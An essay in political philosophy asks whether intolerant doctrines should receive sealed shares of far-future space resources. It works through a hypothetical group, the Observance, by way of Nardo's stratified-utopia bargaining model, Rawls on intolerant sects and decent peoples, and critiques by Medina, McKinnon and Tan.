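# Should intolerant doctrines get their own sealed share of future resources?

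## The question, and the proposals that raise it

Toleration means leaving alone what one disapproves of. European philosophers have argued since at least the seventeenth century about whether to extend it to people who would not tolerate others in return, and nearly all of that argument concerns groups who live in one state or in neighbouring states. A small recent literature on the far future raises the question in a new setting. Some of its writers imagine dividing the resources of space among rival value systems, with each group free to use its share as it sees fit. Anyone who proposes such a division needs to say how it would treat doctrines that reject tolerance altogether.

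Suppose that ten groups divide 100 units of resources equally, so that each has 10. (A unit could be a star system or a galaxy.) One group, the Observance, lives under a religious law that punishes members who renounce the faith. It teaches that everyone, including people in the other nine groups, ought to live under this law, willing or not. The other nine groups agree on little, but none of them punishes anyone for leaving.

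Each portion is a *share*, meaning resources assigned to one value system, or doctrine, to be used according to that doctrine. The group in control of a share is its *holder*. A share is *sealed* when its holder may not act on the other shares and the other holders may not act inside it. This rule protects the nine and the Observance from each other, and it also means that nobody outside the Observance's share may help an apostate inside it.

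### What toleration involves

Is leaving the Observance alone a way of tolerating it? *Toleration*, Rainer Forst's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, breaks the concept into an objection, an acceptance and a rejection. People who tolerate a practice must think it wrong, since otherwise they are indifferent to it or approve of it. They must also have a reason to put up with it that outweighs the objection without removing it. And there must be a limit past which the reasons against the practice outweigh the reasons for putting up with it. The nine object to the punishment of apostates. They might put up with it for the sake of peace, or out of respect for believers who want a strict law. They might accept a holder that fined apostates but not one that killed them.

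Writers disagree about whether the tolerant party needs the power to interfere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* defines toleration as deliberately not stopping something one judges negatively and could stop. Forst thinks this is too strict, because a powerless minority can be tolerant if it would not suppress others even given the chance. The stricter definition suits the present subject better, because it shows that a seal can end toleration. On the day of the division, the nine can still refuse the Observance its 10 units, so agreeing to the share may be an act of toleration. Once a perfect seal is in place, they can no longer stop the punishments, so on the strict definition their inaction is no longer toleration.

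The same goes for the Observance. If it leaves its neighbours in peace only because it cannot reach them, it is not tolerating them on either account, since Forst too requires that the restraint be voluntary. Ten equal shares look a good deal like a form of toleration he describes, in which groups of roughly equal power put up with one another because the alternative is conflict. His example is the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, under which German princes chose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own lands. He adds that such a peace may not last, since a group that grows stronger may no longer see a reason to keep it.

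### Where the idea of separate shares comes from

The idea of a society made of many separate societies is older than the literature on space. Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, argued for it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In a self-published article, *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) quotes Nozick's line that "utopia will consist of utopias" and claims that some version of this idea has arguably become the nearest thing to a consensus among people who write about good futures after advanced AI. That is one reader's impression of a small circle of authors. Nozick's communities were voluntary and people could leave them, which a sealed share does not guarantee.

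Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a simple form of the cosmic version in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research institute that studies how the long-run future might go well. They imagine a society in which most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group endorses total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way and builds a utopia that ordinary people would recognise. The utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach and fill them with whatever produces the most wellbeing.

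Both sides gain because they want different amounts of resources. On the ordinary view, a flourishing civilisation in one galaxy already achieves most of the possible value, so people who hold this view place little value on the rest of the universe. For the utilitarians, value keeps growing with resources, and losing one galaxy out of a very large number matters little to them. Each group ends up with something close to the best future it can imagine. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade might bring this about even if one group were a much smaller minority than the other, and they expect superintelligent AI to help by making contracts that nobody can break.

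Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful about compromise when both sides' values scale with resources. In their example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which deity to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Although Bob's outlook seems closer to Annie's, she has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, because no single act of worship can serve two gods. In cases like Annie and Bob's, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that any compromise would do much better than each side keeping its own resources. The Observance and a rival faith among the nine would be in roughly the same position, so if they can't strike a good bargain, each is left with its own share.

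### *Stratified Utopia*

The most detailed proposal is Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025), an essay posted to the forum LessWrong. Nardo sorts human values into two clusters. Mundane values concern things like friends, children and weekend parties. Modest resources are enough to satisfy them, and they focus on the near future and on physical things near Earth. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are satisfied in proportion to the resources devoted to them, and they apply equally to all places and times. Nardo would divide resources into shells around the Earth, using the near ones for mundane values and the distant ones for exotic values. The innermost shell is the present world without its atrocities, and the outermost holds matter arranged for purposes that people today might not understand.

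A bargaining model backs this up. Let *x* be the fraction of near resources that goes to the exotic side and *y* the fraction of distant resources that goes to it. The two sides' utilities are

- mundane: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)
- exotic: *x* + 100*y*

so each side values one kind of resource a hundred times as much as the other kind. If the parties fail to agree, they split everything in half, and each gets 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything near and the exotic side everything distant, each gets 100, a gain of 49.5. The Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains, selects exactly this point. One can see why by adding the utilities: the total is 101 − 99*x* + 99*y*, which is largest when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, and at that point the gains are also equal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which equalises the parties' gains in proportion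 to the most each could hope for, gives the same answer. The reverse division leaves each side with 1.

Neither formula contains a term for what the other side does with its resources, but the Observance's would. The model can be extended to such a party by subtracting a penalty *c*(1 − *x*) from the exotic side's utility, though this extension is not Nardo's. Here *c* measures how much the exotic side minds the mundane way of life when the mundane side has all the near resources. Moving from the even split to Nardo's division now changes the exotic side's utility by 49.5 − 0.5*c*, so the move benefits it when *c* is below 99 and harms it when *c* is above 99. Holding all the distant resources is worth 100 to this party, so it breaks even when it minds its neighbours' conduct about as much as it values everything it would have for itself.

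So people who want to impose their doctrine on everyone may still be open to bargaining, depending on how much they care about other people's errors compared with their own lives. Ramsahoye reaches a similar view without algebra. He argues that even a culture that would take over everything if it could might accept a region of its own, because something is better than nothing, though he notes that its acceptance might be a deception.

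A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* raised a harder case, in which some people's ideal worlds are worse than nothing to others. One person might see wild nature as full of suffering, while another sees a world fully managed by AI as a kind of torture. Nardo replied that the proposal is based on the values people actually hold, which mostly don't conflict in this way, but admitted to having no good answer for a party whose only wish is that something should not exist on Earth. Nardo thought disputes over sacred sites were more common and gave the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built and others would mourn the loss of the mosque that stood in its way. Nardo's admission concedes a good deal, since religions that claim authority over everyone are not rare.

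Nardo also wants firewalls, which stop information from the outer shells reaching the inner ones. They would let people go on caring about ordinary life without knowing that it is tiny on a cosmic scale. They would also protect people further in from beings in distant galaxies, who might change their values by offering trades, presenting arguments or making themselves known. A firewall blocks information in one direction, whereas a seal forbids action in both. A firewall would stop a sermon beamed from the Observance into another share, but the sermon would break a seal only if persuasion counts as acting on someone.

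Firewalls would keep people in the inner shells from knowing that the outer ones exist. Nardo grants that this seems unjust to them, since their lives are worse by most measures of welfare. The suggested remedy is to move them outward when they die, if they would endorse it on reflection. An apostate in the Observance behind a similar barrier would not know there was anywhere else to go.

Nardo puts the chance of a lasting division of resources by distance from Earth at about 5%. This is the product of four guesses: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens, 45% that holders of the two kinds of values still want different resources by then, and 30% that the division lasts. Nardo calls the multiplication naive and says that more thought could easily move the numbers. In the comments, Nardo gave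 "maybe 5-10%" and admitted to starting from an attractive future and then looking for reasons to expect it. Ten equal shares, or shares that follow some other rule, would need a separate estimate.

### Inward intolerance, outward intolerance and power

People who call a group intolerant may mean that it treats its own members badly, that it wants to rule everybody else, or that it is about to try. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes intolerance toward a group's own members, toward the liberal society around it, and toward international bodies. The distinction matters more when groups hold separate shares, because a seal is supposed to stop a holder from harming outsiders and does nothing to protect the people inside.

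A holder is *inwardly intolerant* when it denies equal liberty to those under its own rule. It is *outwardly intolerant* when it believes its doctrine ought to govern everyone, including people in other shares, whether or not they agree. Hoping that everyone will convert voluntarily does not count. Either trait can occur alone. A closed order might punish apostates harshly and take no interest in outsiders. A republic with complete freedom at home might believe that it should force its constitution on the other nine, which would make it outwardly intolerant by this definition even if the constitution is good.

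Power is separate from both. Many people believe the whole world should live as they do but have no way to bring it about. A holder is a *genuine threat* only if it has an outward aim and the means to carry it out against other shares. Whether it has the means depends on facts that can't be learned from its doctrine, such as whether a holder can defend its share against attack.

The Observance is inwardly intolerant, because it punishes apostasy, and outwardly intolerant, because it thinks its law should bind people who reject it. The example doesn't settle whether it has the power to act on that belief. It has a tenth of the resources and the other nine together have nine tenths, which suggests that it could not overrun them all, though it might manage against one of them alone. Forst gives a reason to keep these three points separate. He warns that "no toleration of the intolerant" is a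 dangerous slogan, because those who apply the label are often one-sided and intolerant themselves. Others can check the claim that the Observance punishes apostates, and the claim that it is building weapons, but if both are described only as "intolerant", evidence for the first can be mistaken for evidence for the second.

### Two questions

Whether the nine should allot the Observance a share is a separate question from when the Observance, if it has one, becomes a genuine threat that the others may act against. A person might oppose the share out of concern for the apostates, while agreeing that the Observance endangers nobody else. Another might allot the share without hesitation and then watch the Observance very closely. The nine must decide on the allotment once, probably before anyone has seen how the Observance behaves with star systems at its disposal, but the question of threat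 stays open for as long as the shares last.

Nobody may get to decide the first question. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) suggests that groups with very different values might come to control separate territories in space, roughly in proportion to their power at the time of settlement. It gives no probability for this, and raises it while arguing that the future could turn out anywhere between excellent and worthless. In that case, the Observance would have its 10 units because it was strong enough to take them, and the nine would have to choose whether to contest a share that already existed. The paper also points out that some groups might use their resources to produce things that are positively bad, and that on some views of value this could make the future as a whole worse than nothing. What happens inside a share therefore counts towards the total value of the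 future, even if it never affects the neighbours.

John Rawls and Karl Popper, the philosophers usually quoted on tolerating the intolerant, address neither question directly. Rawls asked what a just society owes to an intolerant sect among its own citizens, and later how liberal peoples should deal with illiberal ones that already have a territory. Popper asked when an open society may use force against people who refuse to argue. Neither considered whether to give a doctrine a share of the world's resources to govern as it liked, with everyone else bound to stay out. Their arguments have to be extended to cover the Observance, and the extension may fail wherever a sealed share differs from a sect or a neighbouring state.

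## Rawls on one society: tolerate the intolerant until liberty is in danger

In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) discusses how a society should treat an intolerant sect. A sect is intolerant if it rejects the principle of equal liberty, according to the entry on toleration in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* (2015). The sect Rawls has in mind holds no territory. Its members live among people who reject their views, and they vote in the same elections and answer to the same courts as everyone else. Rawls writes about religion, but he thinks the argument extends, with suitable changes, to political parties that would abolish constitutional liberties if they won power, and to university teachers who reject intellectual freedom.

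That principle gives every citizen the same basic freedoms, including freedom of conscience. It is the first of Rawls's two principles of justice (the other governs economic inequality). He defends both by asking what people would agree to in the *original position*, an imagined meeting where people know they have moral and religious convictions but not what these are. They would not let the followers of one faith decide for everyone, since they might turn out to belong to another faith.

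Suppose the Observance were a congregation in Rawls's society, with no share of its own. The other citizens would have to let it preach that everyone ought to live under its law, and let it discipline its members as long as they had a real choice about whether to remain. It could not punish anyone for leaving, because Rawls's state does not recognise apostasy as an offence. So Rawls asks citizens to tolerate a sect that already lacks the power to do what the nine most object to.

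Rawls separates three questions about an intolerant sect: whether it can complain if others refuse to tolerate it, when others have a right to refuse, and for what purpose they may use that right.

### Whether the sect can complain

Rawls says that an intolerant sect has no right to complain when others don't tolerate it. His premise is that people may not object to treatment that their own principles would lead them to inflict on others in similar circumstances. To complain, in his sense, is to protest in good faith that someone has violated a principle both sides accept. If the Observance ran a city and closed every other house of worship, its members might be furious when another government closed their temple, but they would have no such principle to appeal to. Rawls later makes a similar point about two egoists, one of whom deceives the other. The victim may be angry, but he has no ground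 for complaint, because he accepts no principle of justice that the deceiver has broken.

Rawls considers how a devout member of the sect could answer this. The believer acts on the principle that everyone should obey God and accept the truth. He makes no exception for himself, so he asks for nothing that he denies to others. In his view, other people have failed to follow the correct principle.

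Rawls replies that this principle, even if true, gives no one authority over another person's interpretation of it. Everyone might agree that God's will should be done and still disagree about what God wants. Two rival sects could both accept the principle and each conclude that it permits them to suppress the other. A principle for regulating people's claims on one another has to settle such conflicts, and Rawls thinks people in the original position would insist on an equal right to decide what their religious duties are. Those who submit to an authority they think infallible are using that right, and they remain free to change their minds.

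The believer could still object that his principle permits the suppression of error, and that a government that closes the temple is suppressing the truth. The government would then not be acting on his principle. Whether his objection is inconsistent depends on whether he believes that people may suppress *error* or that they may suppress *what they take to be error*. Rawls needs the second, broader description. He argues that people who disagree about what is erroneous can only apply the broader version to one another. That seems right to me as an account of politics, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only the difference between true and false religion matters.

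### Why that gives nobody a right to suppress it

Rawls argues that even though an intolerant sect cannot complain about being suppressed, it doesn't follow that we may suppress it. Similarly, a thief has no standing to protest when someone steals from him, but a court may still convict whoever robbed him. (The example is not Rawls's.) Other citizens may object to the sect's suppression without speaking on its behalf, because anyone may object when a government denies someone equal liberty without sufficient reason.

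Citizens of a just society also have what Rawls calls a natural duty to uphold its constitution. Other people's willingness to act unjustly does not release them from this duty. They are released only if there are considerable risks to their own legitimate interests. Rawls argues that everyone in the original position would agree to a right of self-preservation, because justice doesn't require people to stand by while others destroy the basis of their existence. Tolerant citizens may therefore refuse toleration when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that they are in danger.

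Rawls words his rule for restricting the intolerant in two ways. When he introduces it, the tolerant must believe that intolerance is necessary for their own security. In his conclusion, they must believe that their own security and that of the institutions of liberty are in danger. Danger is easier to show than necessity, because milder measures might be enough to meet a threat. But he writes that citizens should limit the freedom of the intolerant only when preserving equal liberty requires it, so he probably meant necessity throughout.

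The words "with reason" exclude some familiar arguments. Rousseau thought that people could not live in peace with neighbours whom they believed to be damned, and he would not have tolerated religions that deny salvation to outsiders. Rawls answers that experience shows otherwise, and that plausible armchair psychology is not enough to justify giving up toleration. The Observance's teaching about outsiders would therefore not by itself prove danger. Rawls also sets tests for how certain and how close the danger must be.

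Rawls says that citizens may always force the intolerant to respect the liberty of others, so tolerating a sect does not mean letting it attack people. If members of the Observance beat an apostate, the police arrest them, but the congregation keeps its right to worship and preach.

### Why Rawls expects the sect to soften

Rawls has a reason for patience besides the duty to uphold the constitution. He thinks a just society tends to be stable, meaning that when tendencies to injustice arise, other forces work to preserve the justice of the whole. One of these forces is the loyalty that people tend to develop over time, other things equal, to a just constitution that protects their liberties and benefits them. An intolerant sect that enjoys freedom of worship for long enough will therefore tend to lose its intolerance and accept liberty of conscience.

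Rawls attaches two provisos. The sect must not be strong enough at the outset to impose its will, and it must not grow so fast that loyalty has no time to form. Rawls gives no numbers, but made-up ones show how the growth proviso works. Suppose a sect has 1,000 members in a city of 100,000. Each year it recruits 3 people for every 100 members, while 5 in every 100 members come to accept liberty of conscience. The number of intolerant members falls by about 2% a year and halves in roughly 34 years. If the sect instead recruits 10 for every 100, it grows by about 5% a year and passes 10,000 members in under 50 years, even though the same share of members come to accept liberty of conscience each year.

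Rawls admits that if the sect breaks one of the provisos, the forces of stability may fail to convert it, leaving a practical dilemma "which philosophy alone cannot resolve". Whether to limit the sect's liberty then depends on the circumstances. A theory of justice describes the just constitution, which is the goal, and people who know the facts have to judge how to protect it. He adds only that these people should remember the natural strength of free institutions and not assume that every drift towards injustice will win out.

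This concession is larger than it may look, because the sects that frighten people are mostly strong or fast-growing. For those, Rawls gives a standard for judging what to do but doesn't reach a conclusion. His confident advice is about sects that are weak or slow to spread.

### What suppression may be for

Rawls says the tolerant may limit only the liberty of the intolerant, and only to preserve equal liberty under a just constitution. They may not restrict the sect to maximise liberty. A government can't, for example, justify silencing 1,000 people on the grounds that 99,000 others would be a little freer and total liberty would increase. Rawls rejects adding up liberty across people in this way, just as he does for welfare.

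Rawls adds that the intolerant themselves would acknowledge the principles of that constitution in the original position. This is meant to show that the restriction treats them fairly, but it is unlikely to satisfy them, because people in the original position don't know their own beliefs. A member of the Observance could say that a version of himself who had forgotten his faith has no right to make agreements for him. Rawls later stopped trying to win over people like this. *Militant Intolerant People* (Medina, 2010) quotes passages from his late work in which he writes that political liberalism does not engage those who reject constitutional democracy.

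### Containment

By the time of *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls had also changed his vocabulary and was sorting doctrines by whether the people who hold them are reasonable. Reasonable people are ready to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do. A free society will also include some unreasonable and even mad doctrines. In a sentence Medina quotes, Rawls writes that the task is to "contain them" so that they cannot damage the society's unity or justice.

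Containment is compatible with the rule in section 35, since a doctrine that undermines nothing does not need to be contained. But *A Theory of Justice* describes the sect as fellow citizens whom freedom will probably make more tolerant, whereas the later sentence describes it as a hazard for others to manage. Medina reads Rawls as holding that a society may suppress a doctrine that really would undermine its unity and justice, and cites his remark that no society can include within itself all forms of life. Rawls would allow political speech to be suspended only in a constitutional crisis.

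### Medina's objection

Medina thinks that the hope behind Rawls's patience is empirically dubious. If an intolerant group fails to persuade the majority, it will probably stay on the fringe of society, and life on the fringe may breed an alienation that makes its members more radical. They may also take the majority's calm for condescension or hypocrisy. They believe that if they ever became strong enough to challenge the state it would stop tolerating them, so they regard its toleration as a sham. (On Rawls's own rule, they're right about what the state would do.)

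Medina's cases are the Weimar Republic and the Second Spanish Republic. Weimar allowed extreme parties on the right and left to preach the overthrow of the constitution and to compete for power, and their struggle helped destroy the republic. Rawls attributed Weimar's fall to its traditional elites, who had stopped supporting it. Medina replies that Rawls neglected what the extremists did.

Medina concedes that neither Germany nor Spain had a long tradition of constitutional democracy, whereas the United States, which did, came through a civil war without permanently giving up its freedoms. Rawls could also say that Weimar falls under his exception. The Nazi party's share of the national vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932, which left very little time for loyalty to the constitution to take hold. Weimar therefore doesn't refute the claim that slow-growing sects soften,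 but it does show that a movement can go from negligible to powerful within four years. Citizens who had been waiting for it to soften would have had to notice the change and act very quickly.

Medina suggests that life on the margins would probably radicalise people, but offers no study to support this. On motives, Medina cites research by the economist Alan Krueger against the common belief that Islamic terrorists are poor and uneducated, and concludes that political convictions and grievances drive them more than personal hardship does. If that is true of militants generally, the benefits of living under a just constitution may do little to win them over. But Rawls's principle concerns liberties as well as material advantages, and a state that protects a sect's worship removes at least one grievance. The evidence on either side is thin. In section 35, Rawls cites no historical cases of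 a sect that softened, and Medina's two republics are not evidence about the many small sects that never came near power.

### Tolerating citizens who weaken the state

Catriona McKinnon accepts that intolerant citizens can do harm without breaking any law, but thinks the state should still tolerate them. In *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal* (2013), she argues against the political theorist Peter Jones, who holds that a liberal state has no need to tolerate its citizens. Jones sees the state as a neutral referee that has nothing to tolerate because it doesn't take sides against anyone's way of life.

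McKinnon imagines a country called Liberalia, where most people accept Rawls's principles on moral grounds. An earlier regime required men by law to wear bowler hats in public, for religious reasons. A group called the milliners wants that law back, and their rivals, the secularists, want to ban the hats. Some members of both groups knock hats off heads or attack bareheaded men, and the state prosecutes them as it would any criminals. The more interesting members are those McKinnon calls passive, who obey the law, campaign and recruit, but would oppress the other group if they had the power. They accept the constitution only because they currently can't replace it.

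These people weaken Liberalia in two ways. Each convert leaves one fewer citizen who freely supports just institutions, and as that support shrinks, the state has to rely more on force. The campaign also harms the men it targets. McKinnon draws on Rawls's idea of the social bases of self-respect, the public conditions that let people see themselves as the equals of others. Men who wear bowler hats lose some of these social bases when a large minority of citizens openly deny them a freedom that those citizens claim for themselves.

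So the state shouldn't be neutral towards the milliners and secularists. It may teach children that leaving a religion is no crime, or forbid racial discrimination in employment, to strengthen the attitudes that the campaigns weaken. But it will not silence the campaigners or stop them recruiting, because they violate nobody's rights. This is toleration in the strict sense, since the state opposes the campaigners and has the power to interfere but holds back. McKinnon's principled reason for this restraint is that freedom of speech and association protect each person's ability to live as they see fit. She also points out that Rawls's hope of turning intolerant people into committed citizens depends on the restraint, because people can't learn to value a freedom they are never allowed to have.

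McKinnon's argument goes further than Rawls's remark that there is no reason to deny freedom to the intolerant while the constitution is secure, because she asks the state to hold back even while its support is eroding. But the campaigners in her example pose no imminent threat to anyone's rights, and she stipulates that their lobbying will never succeed. Liberalia is therefore a poor guide to a country where the milliners might win the next election, and McKinnon gives no reason for such a country to abandon Rawls's rule of self-protection.

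The legal philosopher William Edmundson is less satisfied with Rawls's view of schooling. *Tolerating the Conditionally Tolerant* (Edmundson 2020) argues that state-approved early education must do more than tell children they won't be jailed for losing their faith. Neither its abstract nor that of an earlier version, *Charlie Hebdo Meets Utility Monster* (2016), makes a claim about dividing resources, though the earlier title seems to suggest one. Nozick's utility monster is a creature that gets so much more wellbeing from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Both abstracts conclude that Rawls's treatment of illiberal groups inside a society does not fit easily with his rules for living alongside illiberal but "decent" peoples abroad. That tension matters for the Observance because it resembles a domestic sect when the resources are divided and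 a foreign country afterward.

### The Observance, premise by premise

Rawls never discussed sealed shares, so applying his argument to the Observance means extending it.

The rule on complaint also applies to dividing resources. The Observance thinks its law should govern everyone, and if it controlled the division, it would leave the nine no share to run as they see fit. So if the nine refused it 10 units, it could not complain on any principle it would follow in their place. The rule depends only on how the Observance would treat others, which sealing its share would not change.

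The closed order, which punishes its own apostates but takes no interest in outsiders, is a harder case. It would leave the others their shares, so it seems entitled to complain if they deny it one. One could answer that it refuses its members any say over how they live, so it can't object when others refuse it a say. The two answers differ over whether the principle protects groups or individuals. Rawls assigns liberty of conscience to individuals, which favours the second, harsher answer, though the order may reply that the resources are being divided among groups, not individuals.

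After the move, it is still true that an intolerant group can lack grounds for complaint without others being entitled to suppress it, because that is a point of logic. Rawls's limit on the ends that can justify suppression also still applies. A total utilitarian among the nine might want to refuse the Observance its share because the 10 units would produce more happiness, or even more freedom, if someone else had them. Rawls rules out both reasons. The nine would need to show that equal liberty itself was at stake, and they could try to do so by pointing to the apostates.

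Rawls's argument from self-protection applies only in part to the ten groups. Any group would reserve the right to defend itself, so the nine may act if they sincerely and reasonably believe that the Observance endangers them. But Rawls's rule also protects the institutions of liberty, and the ten groups share no constitution, only the agreement that divides the units. Whether the nine have a duty to uphold that agreement, as Rawls's citizens have a duty to uphold their constitution, depends on whether it is just. People in the original position might well reject it, because none of them would know which share they would live in, and any of them could turn out to be an apostate in the Observance whom no outsider may help.

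Rawls's stability argument does not apply to a sealed share, since the seal keeps out everything he was counting on to change the sect. He expects the sect to soften because its members live under a just constitution that protects their liberties. In a sealed share they live under the religious law. Their children attend the Observance's schools, and its courts try anyone who leaves the faith. They never argue with neighbours of other faiths as fellow citizens, and no state can tell them that apostasy is not a crime.

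Rawls's principle describes people whose own liberties a constitution protects, whereas the seal protects the rulers' freedom to run the share as they like. So the principle doesn't show that the Observance would grow loyal to the division itself, even though it benefits from the seal and its leaders might come to think the arrangement fair after several centuries of peace. They could be grateful for being left alone and still deny everybody else's freedom. Their acceptance might be no more than a truce like the Peace of Augsburg, which Rawls would call a *modus vivendi*. Medina expects militant groups to keep such a truce only until they think they can win.

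Medina's prediction of hardening doesn't fully apply either, because it concerns a minority that feels despised by the society around it, and inside its own share the Observance is the whole of society. The harm that McKinnon describes doesn't reach the nine in the same form, because the seal stops the Observance from recruiting among them, at least if preaching counts as acting on another share. Her reasons for tolerating the milliners also lose some of their force, because the seal keeps the Observance out of the public life in which the milliners might change their minds. A doctrine alone in its own territory might soften, harden or split into factions, and neither Rawls's psychology nor Medina's was designed to predict which.

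That changes the meaning of Rawls's exception. With a tenth of the resources, the Observance is too weak to impose its will on the other nine together. In Rawls's society, the others could therefore safely wait unless it was growing very quickly, because each year under the constitution would make it a little less intolerant. Behind a seal, time has no such effect, so nothing offsets even slow growth in its power. The forces of stability can't convert the Observance, however slowly it grows. Rawls said philosophy alone could not resolve that situation, and the other nine would be in it from the first day.

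## Rawls on separate peoples: which illiberal societies to leave alone

Once the ten groups have moved into their shares, the Observance resembles a foreign country. Rawls sets out a separate theory for foreign countries in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he asks which illiberal societies a liberal democracy should accept as equals and which it may press to change. This is the closest his work comes to the case of groups that each govern their own territory.

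Rawls writes of "peoples" rather than "states" because states traditionally had the power to make war for their own interests and to treat their subjects as they pleased, and he denies peoples both powers. Peoples accept eight principles, most of them familiar from international law. Under them, peoples are independent and equal, keep treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence and within limits, honour human rights, and help societies too poor to govern themselves well. As in his domestic theory, Rawls imagines a meeting behind a veil of ignorance that would agree on these principles, but here the participants represent whole societies and don't know how large or rich their own is.

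### Decent peoples

Liberal societies would accept the eight principles, and Rawls argues that some illiberal societies, which he calls decent, would too. The only kind of decent society he describes in detail is the *decent hierarchical people*.

Such a people has no aggressive aims and pursues its interests through diplomacy and trade. Its religion may seek influence abroad, but only in ways that leave other societies their independence and their religious and civil liberties. Its law must secure a short list of human rights: life, including the means of subsistence; freedom from slavery and forced occupation; personal property; similar treatment of similar cases; and enough liberty of conscience for people to think and worship freely. This liberty need not be equal, so one religion may dominate the government, provided that nobody persecutes the others and their members can practise without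 fear. Because the liberty may be unequal, Rawls thinks the society must let people emigrate and help them do so.

Members take part in politics through groups, such as associations and estates, and not as individual voters. For each group, the government must consult a body that represents it and includes some of its members. These bodies may object to a policy, and officials must answer the objections on their merits. Dissenters who find the answer unsatisfactory may protest again. Judges must sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves a common good that includes everyone, and must be willing to defend the law in public.

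Rawls's example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country with no separation of church and state. Only Muslims may hold high political or judicial office, but other religions flourish, and non-Muslims can rise to the higher ranks of the army. Its theologians understand jihad as a spiritual and moral duty, and its rulers have not sought an empire. Dissent has led to important reforms in the position of women, after judges agreed that the existing rules did not fit the society's own idea of the common good. Rawls thinks something like Kazanistan is the best we can realistically hope for. Tasioulas (2002), in *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, rejects this view as defeatist.

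Rawls doesn't claim that any decent people exists, and he grants that history may show that only democracies reliably protect human rights. He asks whether liberals should tolerate a decent people if there were one. He also assumes that it would be peaceful. He supports his claim that liberal democracies don't fight each other by saying that firmly established ones haven't done so since 1800, but he has no comparable record for decent peoples, because a society that attacked its neighbours would not count as decent.

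### Outlaw states

Rawls calls a state an *outlaw* if it refuses to comply with the Law of Peoples. Most of his discussion concerns aggressors, but he adds in a footnote that a state that plans no attacks is also an outlaw if its policy violates the human rights of a minority. He imagines a developed society resembling the Aztecs. It is harmless to law-abiding neighbours, but it enslaves its own lower class and keeps the younger slaves for human sacrifice. Rawls would first try to convince this society that it must honour human rights to join a system of cooperation that would benefit it. If the offences were egregious and sanctions failed, he would accept intervention by force.

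Rawls justifies these rights by arguing that a society that regularly violates them runs on commands backed by force, and so isn't a system of social cooperation. He doesn't appeal to God or to a philosophical theory of the person, since many decent peoples might reject either.

Rawls also allows milder measures. Peoples can expose an outlaw's cruelties in a public forum, deny it economic help and keep it out of beneficial arrangements. He thinks that even outlaw regimes are not wholly indifferent to criticism, but that criticism alone is unlikely to change them. Well-ordered peoples may go to war in self-defence only if they "sincerely and reasonably believe" that an outlaw's expansionist policies seriously endanger their safety. Rawls used almost the same phrase about citizens who face an intolerant sect.

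A society may also fall short of decency without being an outlaw. Rawls calls a society a *benevolent absolutism* if it honours human rights but gives its members no meaningful part in political decisions. He does not count it as well-ordered, but he says it may defend itself against invasion and that its respect for human rights is enough to rule out forceful intervention. A society's failure to consult its members therefore affects whether other peoples regard it as a full equal, but does not by itself permit them to coerce it.

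### Why treat a decent people as an equal?

In *The Law of Peoples*, tolerating a decent people requires more than restraint. Liberal peoples must also recognise it as an equal member in good standing of the Society of Peoples, and justify their conduct to it with reasons that different peoples can share.

Rawls considers a liberal who argues that some sanction against illiberal societies is always justified because they don't treat everyone as free and equal. He thinks this inference assumes what the liberal needs to prove. A liberal state respects religious and philosophical doctrines that many of its citizens think false, as long as those who hold them accept a reasonable political order. Rawls argues that liberal peoples should likewise respect societies that accept a reasonable international order.

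Rawls also thinks that contempt on one side and resentment on the other do lasting damage, and that belonging to a culture and taking part in its public life is good for people. In his view, decent societies can reform themselves, and respect may encourage them to. Liberals who believe their institutions are better should trust others to notice in time. His case rests partly on the danger of error and arrogance among those who propose sanctions, but he also thinks some features of decent institutions deserve respect in themselves. He even objects to a liberal government subsidising other peoples to become more liberal, though private citizens may raise money for that purpose.

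Rawls argues that a society that denies equality to its members can still be treated as an equal among peoples, just as a government can consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals although only the Catholic Church has a hierarchy. But that government also guarantees that Catholics can leave their church, and no government stands above Kazanistan to guarantee that its members can leave.

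### The charge that Rawls tolerates abroad what he rejects at home

The political philosopher Kok-Chor Tan bases his main objection on this gap. In *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples* (1998) and *Critical Notice* (2001), he argues that Rawls's analogy between tolerating illiberal beliefs at home and tolerating decent hierarchical peoples abroad fails. Inside a liberal state, people with illiberal beliefs live under a constitution that protects everyone's liberty. The state tolerates their religion or philosophy, but it does not accept a rival political system as an equally good alternative to liberalism. Tan says a decent hierarchical people is a rival political system, and consistent liberals must judge it as one.

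Rawls's standard for citizens sharpens the contrast. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) he says that anyone who would deny some citizens religious liberty must give those citizens reasons they could accept as free and equal people. It isn't enough that they can understand the reasons, as Michael Servetus, whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why Calvin wanted him dead. Closing high office to non-Muslims is far milder than burning heretics, but Rawls would not let a liberal democracy do that either.

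Tan does not want liberal states to invade Kazanistan. He accepts that they may have to put up with hierarchical societies for the sake of peace, but thinks they should regard this as a practical accommodation and not as part of an ideally just world. In *International Toleration*, Tan (2005) separates judging a society from acting on the judgement, and reads Rawls as leaving liberals no principled ground for criticising decent peoples. That overstates the difference between them, since Rawls says liberal peoples have the right to raise critical objections to decent societies. Rawls and Tan disagree about whether governments should officially treat Kazanistan as a society in good standing or as an injustice they have reason to live with.

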